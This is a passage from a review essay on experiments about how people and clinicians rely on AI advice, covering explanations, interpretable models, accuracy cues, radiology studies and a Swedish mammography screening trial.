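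This pattern may arise because people who learn the right answer after each case can find out which explanations go with mistakes. For example, they might learn that a classifier is usually wrong when its heat map highlights a rib. Without the answers, they can judge an explanation only by whether it seems sensible. But none of the experiments randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so some other difference between the experiments may explain the pattern.

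*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to testing feedback, although it does not test explanations. In the first of its two experiments, participants received feedback, and their reliance on helpful and unhelpful assistants diverged as they received more of it. The second experiment recruited 144 psychology undergraduates and gave them no feedback, so they never saw the answers. They showed some sensitivity to the assistant's accuracy, but their reliance did not change systematically over the session.

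### A model that anyone can read

Rudin would replace opaque models with interpretable ones. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how people use such a model in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side from eight facts about each, with help from a simple formula. Some could see the formula, and others saw only its predictions. One version of the formula used only two of the facts, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other used all eight and was about equally accurate.

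People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what it would predict, so it was interpretable in the ordinary sense. But on typical apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people followed an eight-fact formula they couldn't see. Following it would have helped them, since the formula alone was more accurate on average than the people using it. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula also said they were more confident in its predictions, even though they didn't rely on it more.

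The most surprising result was that people who saw the formulas corrected the price of a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment less than people who saw only the predictions. The formula priced the apartment far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Anyone reading the two-fact version could see that it ignored bedrooms. According to premise 3 of the argument against opaque tools, an expert needs to know which facts an output already reflects before she can add her own. The participants who saw the formulas had this knowledge but still did worse than those who saw only the predictions.

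The same thing happened in the second experiment, which cut all the prices to a tenth so that they would look normal to people outside New York. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they heard about the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could then calculate the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

If someone's first estimate is $800,000, the model predicts $1.2 million and the final estimate is $1 million, the weight is 0.5. The weight people gave the predictions was about the same for the visible two-fact formula, the hidden eight-fact formula, and the hidden formula when the researchers attributed its predictions to a human expert. This time, seeing a formula did not make people worse at correcting the prediction for the odd apartment.

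Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment, and that making their own estimates first had prevented this. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the price less than those who didn't. With the warning, the two groups did not differ significantly. The harm therefore seems to come from how a model is displayed and can be avoided, but even then, people who saw the formula did no better than those who didn't.

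### Reasons for right and wrong advice

In many early studies that reported a benefit from explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the participants. Anything that made people follow it more often would raise their accuracy, even if they followed it blindly. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Everyone learned the correct answer after each decision and earned more for getting more right.

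All the participants who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that LIME or a person had picked out as most important. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words for that answer were right 88 percent of the time.

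Bansal and colleagues found synergy on all three tasks with a tool that gave no reasons, so the strong reading of conclusion A, that people can't achieve synergy with an opaque tool at all, is false for this kind of work. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people found the AI's mistakes on those reviews easy to spot.

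The researchers also tried adaptive explanations, which argued for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. These made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases but did not significantly improve their accuracy, perhaps because people can doubt the AI's answer without knowing the right one. People still liked good explanations. On the beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw adaptive highlights chosen by a person said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

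Seven tasks in the feedback analysis paired explanations with feedback, and Bansal and colleagues' three tasks supplied 36 of the 65 effect sizes from those seven. The positive synergy across the seven tasks may be due more to people and AI being evenly matched than to the explanations, since people in Bansal and colleagues' experiments also achieved synergy without explanations.

In a preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found that explanations affected how often people followed an AI more than how well they judged when to follow it. Appropriate reliance, which means following right advice or overriding wrong advice, was 61.8 percent with the overall advice alone, 63.9 percent with explanations, and 66.9 percent with explanations and separate advice based on each type of data. The groups with higher rates followed the AI more often but were no better at telling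 right advice from wrong. Because the AI was right 75 percent of the time, someone who always followed it would have scored 75 percent.

### Heat maps in a factory

The clearest success among these experiments took place in a Siemens electronics factory. For *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) recruited every available worker on one shift. Each worker had 35 minutes to inspect 200 product images and mark each product as faultless or defective. Together, the workers made 9,600 decisions. Everyone saw an AI's quality score from 0 to 100 and a picture of a faultless product for comparison. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of where the defect might be.

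Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faultless products passed and the share of defective ones caught. It was 88.6 percent with the score alone and 96.3 percent with the heat map, while the AI alone reached 95.6 percent. Heat maps improved both sides of appropriate reliance:

| | Score alone | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% |
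| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Caught defective products | 82.0% | 93.0% |

Workers in both groups took about five seconds per image. Nearly three quarters of those with heat maps did better than the AI alone. This looks like synergy, but no group worked without AI, so some workers might have done as well unaided.

The task suits heat maps unusually well. If the map highlights a corner of a circuit board, the worker can compare that corner with the picture of the faultless product and see whether a component is missing. She is checking the product more than the AI's reasoning, much as a radiologist can look again at a spot that a classifier has marked. A map could therefore help her even if it described the network's calculation poorly, as long as it highlighted the right place. A control group with random or deliberately misplaced maps would show how much of the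 benefit depends on what the maps highlight. This matters because random highlighting also helped people in the experiment on fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

The apartment buyers' formula correctly showed how the model had reached a price, but it gave people nothing comparable to check, because they couldn't tell an odd apartment's price from its description. This difference between the two tasks may explain more of the results than the difference between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations.

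### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants saw an AI's prediction either alone or with an explanation that appeared word by word. They followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, though participants were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw the prediction alone.

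*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved 24.6 percent of a set of abstract visual puzzles alone and between 53.5 and 60.5 percent with an AI's answer. Adding explanations, heat maps or predicted probabilities made no significant difference. In every group with AI, people agreed with correct answers far more often than they corrected incorrect ones. The participants could solve only a quarter of the puzzles themselves and so had little to compare an explanation with, which makes the experiment weak evidence of how experts could use one.

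Making people more cautious is not enough to make them rely on AI appropriately either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered LSAT questions and estimated quantities from images with a language model's help. Researchers tried a permanent warning, highlights on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. People who become warier of all advice also reject more good advice. In some groups, participants became more confident after relying on the model badly.

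The more promising designs make an answer easier to check. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made claims about a dataset, and some people could open a citation showing the steps of the analysis behind each claim. They tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people without citations did. Showing people the program code instead did not lower ratings of incorrect claims as much, presumably because the cited steps were easier to follow. However, participants only rated the claims and did not make decisions with consequences.

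Flaws in an explanation can also warn people that the AI's answer is unreliable. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants said they had treated logical fallacies this way. This helps only while wrong answers come with worse arguments, and it may become less useful as models learn to write more consistent ones. Participants who said they were more willing to depend on the AI also followed its advice more often, but their stated willingness explained only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. Those who used the explanations more tended to be more willing to depend on the AI, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to be less willing. Since participants chose what to use, this doesn't show that reading explanations made anyone more trusting.

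### Telling people when the AI is reliable

A developer can tell people how often an AI is right instead of giving reasons for its answers. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) argues that doctors need to know the AI's accuracy on cases like the one in front of them. It cites an experiment with 272 people in which stating the AI's accuracy on similar past cases improved participants' decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

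Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in full in *Beyond Predictions*. The participants were ordinary American adults, not doctors. They read census data on 40 people, including age, education and weekly working hours, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI judged 80 percent of them correctly. Participants practised on ten cases first and received feedback after every decision.

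| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Its answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| Its answer and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

To find similar people, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict the AI's mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, and participants then saw how often the AI had been right in the person's group. This method gives one practical answer to the reference class problem in the defence of dose-AI, although the tree was only 66 percent accurate at predicting the AI's mistakes.

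Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Both groups' averages were also above the AI's own 80 percent, which suggests synergy, but Behzad and colleagues did not test that difference. They also recruited the group without AI separately, so assignment to it was not purely random. The comparisons among the four groups with AI are more reliable. Stating the AI's overall accuracy made people follow it more often in general, which does little to help them recognize which answers to reject.

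Gurney and colleagues chose the AI's eight mistakes so that the extra information was helpful for four of them and misleading for the other four. When it was helpful, seeing the AI's accuracy on similar cases cut the odds of following the wrong answer by about 45 percent, compared with seeing the answer alone. When it was misleading, accuracy on similar cases nearly doubled those odds and confidence scores almost tripled them, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Accuracy on similar cases may therefore mislead people less than confidence does, but when the information was misleading, they would have done better with the answer alone. These results are less favourable than the researchers' description of accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

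Participants who saw this information did not say they understood the AI better. That counts in favour of the view that knowing about a tool can partly make up for not knowing its reasons, provided that the knowledge varies from case to case. It also fits premise 2, since the AI's overall record did not help people tell which answers were wrong.

Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, explain why calibration alone is not enough. Suppose a doctor is right about 80 of every 100 patients, and is equally accurate on those who are easy and hard for the AI. One AI is right about 85 and always gives a confidence of 85 percent. It is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor's best option is to follow it every time and get 85 right. A second AI is right about only 80. For half the patients its confidence is 98 percent and it gets 49 of 50 right;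 for the other half its confidence is 62 percent and it gets 31 right. If the doctor follows it for the first half and relies on her own judgment for the second, she gets 49 + 40 = 89 right. The less accurate AI helps her more because its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

Li and Steyvers call this ability metacognitive sensitivity. They found the same effect when they combined 145 people's labels for blurred and distorted photographs with the answers of 20 image classifiers. However, a fixed rule always chose the answer more likely to be right given the stated confidence, and the participants never saw the classifiers' answers. Real users may give the AI's confidence too much or too little weight, although Li and Steyvers cite a study in which language models that accurately expressed their confidence in words helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

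### Novices, short sessions and small payments

The participants in these experiments are rarely experts. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices. In seven, the researchers made up the AI's answers instead of using a working system. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance succeeded in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

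Most novices also lack contextual information. They see the same review or table as the AI, so they can add only their own reading of it. A task with beer reviews therefore barely tests whether opacity stops experts from using what they know. The apartment experiments came closer to testing this because participants saw six facts that the two-fact formula left out, but on ordinary apartments those facts added almost nothing to the formula's accuracy.

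All 370 effect sizes that Berger and colleagues coded came from artificial settings, and 332 came from single-session experiments. A single session is too short to show whether a radiologist would learn over a year which heat maps to distrust, or would stop looking at them. The stakes are also low. Bansal and colleagues' participants earned $3.35 on average for judging 50 reviews, and they did not have to answer to a patient's family for their mistakes. Higher stakes might make people read explanations more carefully, or might make them follow the AI so that they could cite its advice to defend their decisions.

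Explanations can also narrow the gap in accuracy between groups, even when overall accuracy stays about the same. In a simulated parole task in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people were right about 60 percent of the time whether they worked alone, with an AI, or with an AI that came with explanations about fairness. But the average gap between their accuracy for men and for women was 24 percentage points when they worked alone, 17 with the AI, and 11 with the fairness explanations.

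Finally, many of the explanations in these experiments may not have been faithful to how the AI reached its answers, and some could not have been. For the logic questions, a member of Bansal's team condensed arguments from a test-preparation book and wrote others for the remaining answers, because no automatic method produced reasonable ones. These arguments had nothing to do with how the AI had chosen its answer. When such explanations fail to help, we learn how people respond to plausible arguments, but not how they would respond to a model's actual reasons. The visible apartment formula was faithful by construction and didn't help either, but there was far less to explain in it than in a deep network that reads X-rays.

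## Experiments and trials with clinicians

Experiments with beer reviews and apartment prices can't show how an opaque tool affects someone with years of training and her own knowledge of the case. So researchers have also tested AI advice with doctors and other clinicians, usually using the records of past patients, though in Sweden they tested it in breast screening of about 106,000 women.

### An accurate AI that didn't help

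Agarwal and colleagues (revised August 2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital. In a two-by-two design, they saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

The clinical history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This information can change what an image means. A cloudy patch on the lung may be pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, it could be blood, and cancer becomes more likely. The AI was CheXpert, a deep network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each of several conditions without giving reasons. The researchers told the radiologists that the AI did not have access to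 the clinical histories.

Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing a group that used the AI with one that didn't would have required a very large number of participants, so each radiologist worked both with and without it. In the largest group, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' cases, 15 under each of the four conditions. Another 33, at a hospital group in Vietnam, each read 60 patients' cases four times, once under each condition, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget the AI's earlier predictions. The other 35 each read 50 patients' cases without the AI and then again with it.

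Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai also assessed every patient, with access to the clinical history. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50 percent. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with this panel.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it gave the higher probability to the one with the condition 85 percent of the time. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's did so 88 percent of the time, so each prediction contained information the other lacked.

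Seeing the AI's predictions closed 18 percent of the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's, but the radiologists' average error barely changed. Seeing the clinical history cut that error by 4 percent. Paying some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy did not significantly change any of these results.

The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI made radiologists more accurate when it gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. It also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure on their own, and reduced it for those who had already been confident that the patient didn't have the condition. Forty-eight percent of the radiologists did better on average with the AI, and neither experience nor skill reliably predicted which ones.

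### How two errors combine

An ideal reasoner never does worse with more information, because she can always disregard it. The radiologists did do worse in some cases, so they must have been combining the information badly. Agarwal and colleagues describe how with a variant of Bayes' rule:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before seeing it).

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is if the patient has the condition than if the patient doesn't. For an ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight compared with her own judgement.

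A clinician can also misjudge how informative the AI's output is. An ideal reasoner would judge it in light of what she has already seen, but a clinician with signal dependence neglect judges it as if she had seen nothing else.

Suppose that 10 percent of patients have some condition, and that a shadow on one patient's X-ray has led the radiologist to raise the estimate to 50 percent. A well-calibrated AI then gives 40 percent. Taken alone, that output would multiply the original odds by six, but the AI based it partly on the same shadow. The AI usually gives sick patients with such a shadow much more than 40 percent. If an output of 40 percent is three times as common among healthy patients with such a shadow as among sick ones, the radiologist should divide the current odds by three.

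| How the radiologist uses the AI's 40 percent | Her probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| As an ideal reasoner | 25% |
| With too little weight (b = 0.26) | 43% |
| As independent evidence | 86% |
| As independent evidence, with too little weight | 61% |

A radiologist whose only error is to underweight the AI moves from 50 percent in the right direction and stops too early. If the move changes her decision, the ideal reasoner would have changed it too, so the AI can't have made her decision worse. A radiologist who treats the AI as independent moves the wrong way, and would have done better never to see it. Underweighting then actually limits the damage. (Giving an AI too much weight can also make it harmful, but these radiologists on average gave it too little.)

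The last row best matches the data. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26, d was 0.88, and radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves. Models in which they allowed for the overlap fitted much worse. In 22.5 percent of assessments, the ideal response and the response that assumes independence pointed in opposite directions, and the AI raised the average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1 percent, the model predicts that the AI should help, and the error fell by 9.5 points. In the rest, the model makes no firm prediction, and the error rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by frequency, these changes nearly cancel out.

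The experiment shows that experts failed to combine an accurate AI's predictions with their own knowledge, but it doesn't establish that opacity was the cause, because no radiologist saw an explanation. Opacity may well have contributed, since radiologists couldn't tell whether CheXpert had relied on the same shadow they had noticed. But they knew that it had used only the X-ray, which should have warned them that its prediction and their own judgement were based on mostly the same evidence. If they ignored that, it isn't obvious that a heat map would have made them take it into account.

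The radiologists also had little chance to learn how the AI's judgement related to their own. Before starting, they saw 50 examples of its output, but had no record of their own judgements alongside the AI's and the right answers. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) provided some of this information to a small group of radiologists who diagnosed prostate cancer from MRI scans. After one round of cases, they learned how accurate they had been alone and with the AI's help, and how accurate the AI had been by itself. They had done better with the AI than alone, but worse than the AI by itself, because they followed it too seldom. Learning this did not significantly improve their performance in the next round. Overall accuracy figures may be the wrong kind of feedback, since a radiologist can't use them to work out *which* of her disagreements with the AI she tends to get wrong.

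### Clinicians who saw explanations

Explanations should be most useful when a model has learned something wrong, because they could show the doctor that it relies on the wrong evidence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) created this situation in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant reviewed written cases and X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure, and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

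The participants first judged two cases without AI and were right 73 percent of the time. They then judged six more with an AI's predictions, three from a sound model and three from a deliberately biased one. A biased model might, for example, predict pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the participants also saw heat maps. For the biased predictions, the maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

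| AI's predictions | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a problem for the claim that explanations give experts what they lack. According to Premise 2 of the argument, an expert without reasons can't tell whether an output is right in the case at hand. Here the reasons shown were plainly bad, yet most clinicians who followed the model without seeing them would apparently have followed it after seeing them too.

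The maps may have performed poorly partly because the participants weren't radiologists. A coloured patch in an odd place could mean that the model is biased or that it has detected something the doctor missed, and it takes some knowledge of how image models fail to conclude that it is biased.

Clearer explanations don't necessarily lead to better decisions, though. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant. A choice counted as right if it matched the consensus of specialists. Recommendations from a machine-learning model did not significantly improve the choices. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a short, easily understood explanation, the kind designers usually aim for, clinicians chose significantly worse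 than they did without any help.

The best result for explanations comes from an experiment with brain scans, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), since published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees looked for bleeding inside the skull. They all read the same 50 CT scans in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with its answer plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80 percent of cases.

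*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that correct AI advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI. For someone who correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 scans without AI, that would mean about 88. Annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice, and they improved performance most on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Reading time hardly changed, presumably because checking an annotation also takes a moment.

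That factor of 1.84 applies only to cases where the AI was right, so it overstates what a hospital would gain from an AI that is wrong one time in five. Like the heat maps in the electronics factory, the annotations mainly show the doctor where to look, and she can usually see for herself whether there is blood.

The title of Gaube and colleagues' paper refers to their finding that rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. This is partly because an AI that is usually right gives doctors more correct advice to reject than wrong advice to accept. For example, if an AI is right on 40 of 50 scans, a doctor who rejects only 15 percent of the correct advice but accepts 40 percent of the wrong advice will still get more cases wrong through underreliance (six) than through overreliance (four).

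An experiment that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 suggests the opposite. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did, and they performed best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. The AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when an image contained unusual features or stray marks. This is encouraging for joint decisions, because a doctor can see these without knowing the AI's reasons, and could learn to give her own judgement more weight when she does.

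These four experiments don't support a general rule that clinicians decide better when they are given explanations. Annotations on brain scans helped, heat maps over biased predictions had almost no effect, and simple explanations of bad advice about antidepressants were associated with harm. The differences make some sense if explanations help when they let the doctor check the *patient*, but none of the experiments tested that idea directly.

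### Too little reliance and too much

Clinicians have often shown both the overreliance and the underreliance that Conclusion A of the argument predicts. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* clearly underrelied on AI. They diagnosed each case, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 10 percent of the time (139 of 1,384 cases). They kept their own diagnosis 86 percent of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong, but mainly because they rarely accepted any advice that contradicted them.

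Radiologists who use such tools at work describe much the same habit. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 of them about a program that looks for bleeding in the brain. Half said they trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it disagreed. If doctors trust a tool only when it agrees with them, it can't correct their mistakes. Fewer than one in five found its rate of false alarms acceptable, though, so some of this distrust may be justified.

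*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found the opposite. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard categories and suggestions supposedly from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
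|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very high | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a smaller experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, with AI, and with AI plus GradCAM heat maps. They too sometimes followed wrong advice.

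The design of the experiments probably explains a good deal of why some experts ignore an AI and others defer to it too readily. Dratsch and colleagues built up their system's reputation with ten correct answers in a row. The dermatologists had committed themselves to a diagnosis before they saw any advice, and people are reluctant to go back on an answer. Two other experiments fit this explanation. In the prostate experiment, radiologists followed the AI more when they saw its answer at the start, and in the *Nature Medicine* experiment, explanations increased reliance when they came before the user's own assessment. If this explanation is right, opacity doesn't determine which error experts make, because the tool can be equally opaque in both cases.

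An experiment with 48 physicians, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, suggests that asking doctors to decide before seeing an AI's answer may not cure overreliance. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90 percent to 60, then 50, and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58. Those who had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer did not perform better, and in the final block they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

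Only one physician in eight remarked unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only three in eight said so when asked. This matters for the view that a track record can replace reasons, because a record justifies reliance only while the tool keeps performing as it did, and these physicians mostly failed to notice when it stopped. More than a third of them were still in training, and a real product is unlikely to decline so abruptly. But a slower decline would presumably be harder to notice, so hospitals can't rely on doctors to report it, and someone has to keep measuring the tool's performance.

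### Doctors and language models

A language model can generate reasons for its advice in ordinary medical prose, so it seems to do what MYCIN, an early expert system, was designed to do: explain its advice to doctors. Those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but a doctor can still dispute them.

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. The cases tested decisions about patient care rather than diagnosis. Physicians with the model scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. The model alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it, so the trial showed augmentation but no sign of synergy. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and doctors would find it harder to add anything to a stronger model's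 answers on fully written-out cases, where the model has every fact they have.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues (2025), examined what happens when the model is wrong. The 44 physicians in Pakistan who took part had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI and had been taught to be critical of a language model's recommendations, which they could choose to consult for six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the group with unaltered recommendations.

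The format of the reasons matters too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) that varied how a language model presented its advice to radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance on the advice. A differential diagnosis, the list of candidate diseases that doctors customarily draw up, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Familiarity with such lists may have made the advice look more trustworthy than it was. Step-by-step reasoning gives radiologists more to check. If a step describes a lesion as smooth-edged and the radiologist can see that it isn't, she has caught an error, whether or not that step drove the model's answer.

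This is one of the few experiments in which explanations improved experts' judgement about *when* to follow an AI, and it is worth repeating with other tasks and newer models. It is still hard to say how far doctors fall short of using language models well. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy about the CheXpert experiment notes that Bayes' rule can be used to work out the ideal response to a probability, but there is no such natural benchmark for generative AI.

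### AI in Swedish breast screening

All of these experiments took place away from patients. A Swedish trial tested an opaque model in actual care by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) published the trial's full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*.

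In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a deep network first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk images, marks on the suspicious areas. They decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. For every 1,000 women with breast cancer, screening with AI would detect the cancer in 67 more of them. Interim results had shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, because most mammograms had one reader instead of two.

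Some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, often because of symptoms. If a screening method catches dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer of these. The AI group had 12 percent fewer, 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial did achieve its main aim of ruling out a substantial increase.

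The marks on a mammogram showed these radiologists where to look, but nobody could tell them why it had scored 10. So a medical service can benefit greatly from an opaque model, and at least for this task, such tools can be useful to experts without an explanation.

Two differences may explain why AI helped in Sweden when radiologists gained nothing from CheXpert. First, the AI's most important function in Sweden was to set how many people read each mammogram, which didn't require any radiologist to weigh a probability against her own impression. Radiologists did see the AI's score and may have weighed it badly, but a second reading of the riskiest images could still help. Second, screening involves one question about images that are nearly all normal, and the radiologist usually has little contextual information to add.

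The trial can't show which part of the arrangement produced the benefit. It had no group in which radiologists saw the score without the marks, or in which the AI sorted the mammograms but radiologists didn't see its score. It also had no group with AI alone, so the result shows augmentation of the whole screening service, but it isn't known whether there was synergy, meaning that radiologists and AI together also did better than AI alone.

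### Giving AI and radiologists separate jobs

In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the CheXpert experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that radiologists should perhaps combine their own judgement with an AI's less often, since they do it so poorly. They propose giving the AI and the radiologist different tasks, and describe three ways to do it. The AI can go first, for instance by collecting the relevant history from a patient's records before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can go first, with the AI then drafting the report. Or the hospital can divide the cases, leaving clear-cut ones to the AI and difficult ones to people.

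Agarwal and colleagues calculated what dividing cases between radiologists and AI would achieve in diagnosing cloudy patches on the lung. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and tried a range of dollar values for the harm of missing a disease. A rule used the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI. If the harm of a miss is valued at less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it is valued much higher, radiologists should be involved in 51 percent of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, the most accurate version of this rule reduced the harm from wrong decisions and saved $4.90 per patient.

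The calculation takes the radiologists' errors as given. When Agarwal and colleagues ran it for ideal reasoners instead, collaboration between person and AI became the best choice for most cases once a miss was serious enough. The argument for separation therefore depends on the assumption that doctors will go on combining evidence badly. Training them to reason better is one of the two ways forward suggested in the interview with the MIT initiative. The results from the physicians in Pakistan show that a general course on AI isn't enough, but none of these experiments had doctors practice on hundreds of cases and see the right answer after each.

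The rule also applies to one condition at a time, while a patient may have several. An AI that confidently rules out a cloudy patch may give no result for a broken rib on the same X-ray, and if no radiologist looks, nobody will find it. The AI also decides its cases without the clinical history unless it can read that too, which CheXpert couldn't. Newer models increasingly can, which weakens both this objection and the main reason for involving a radiologist.

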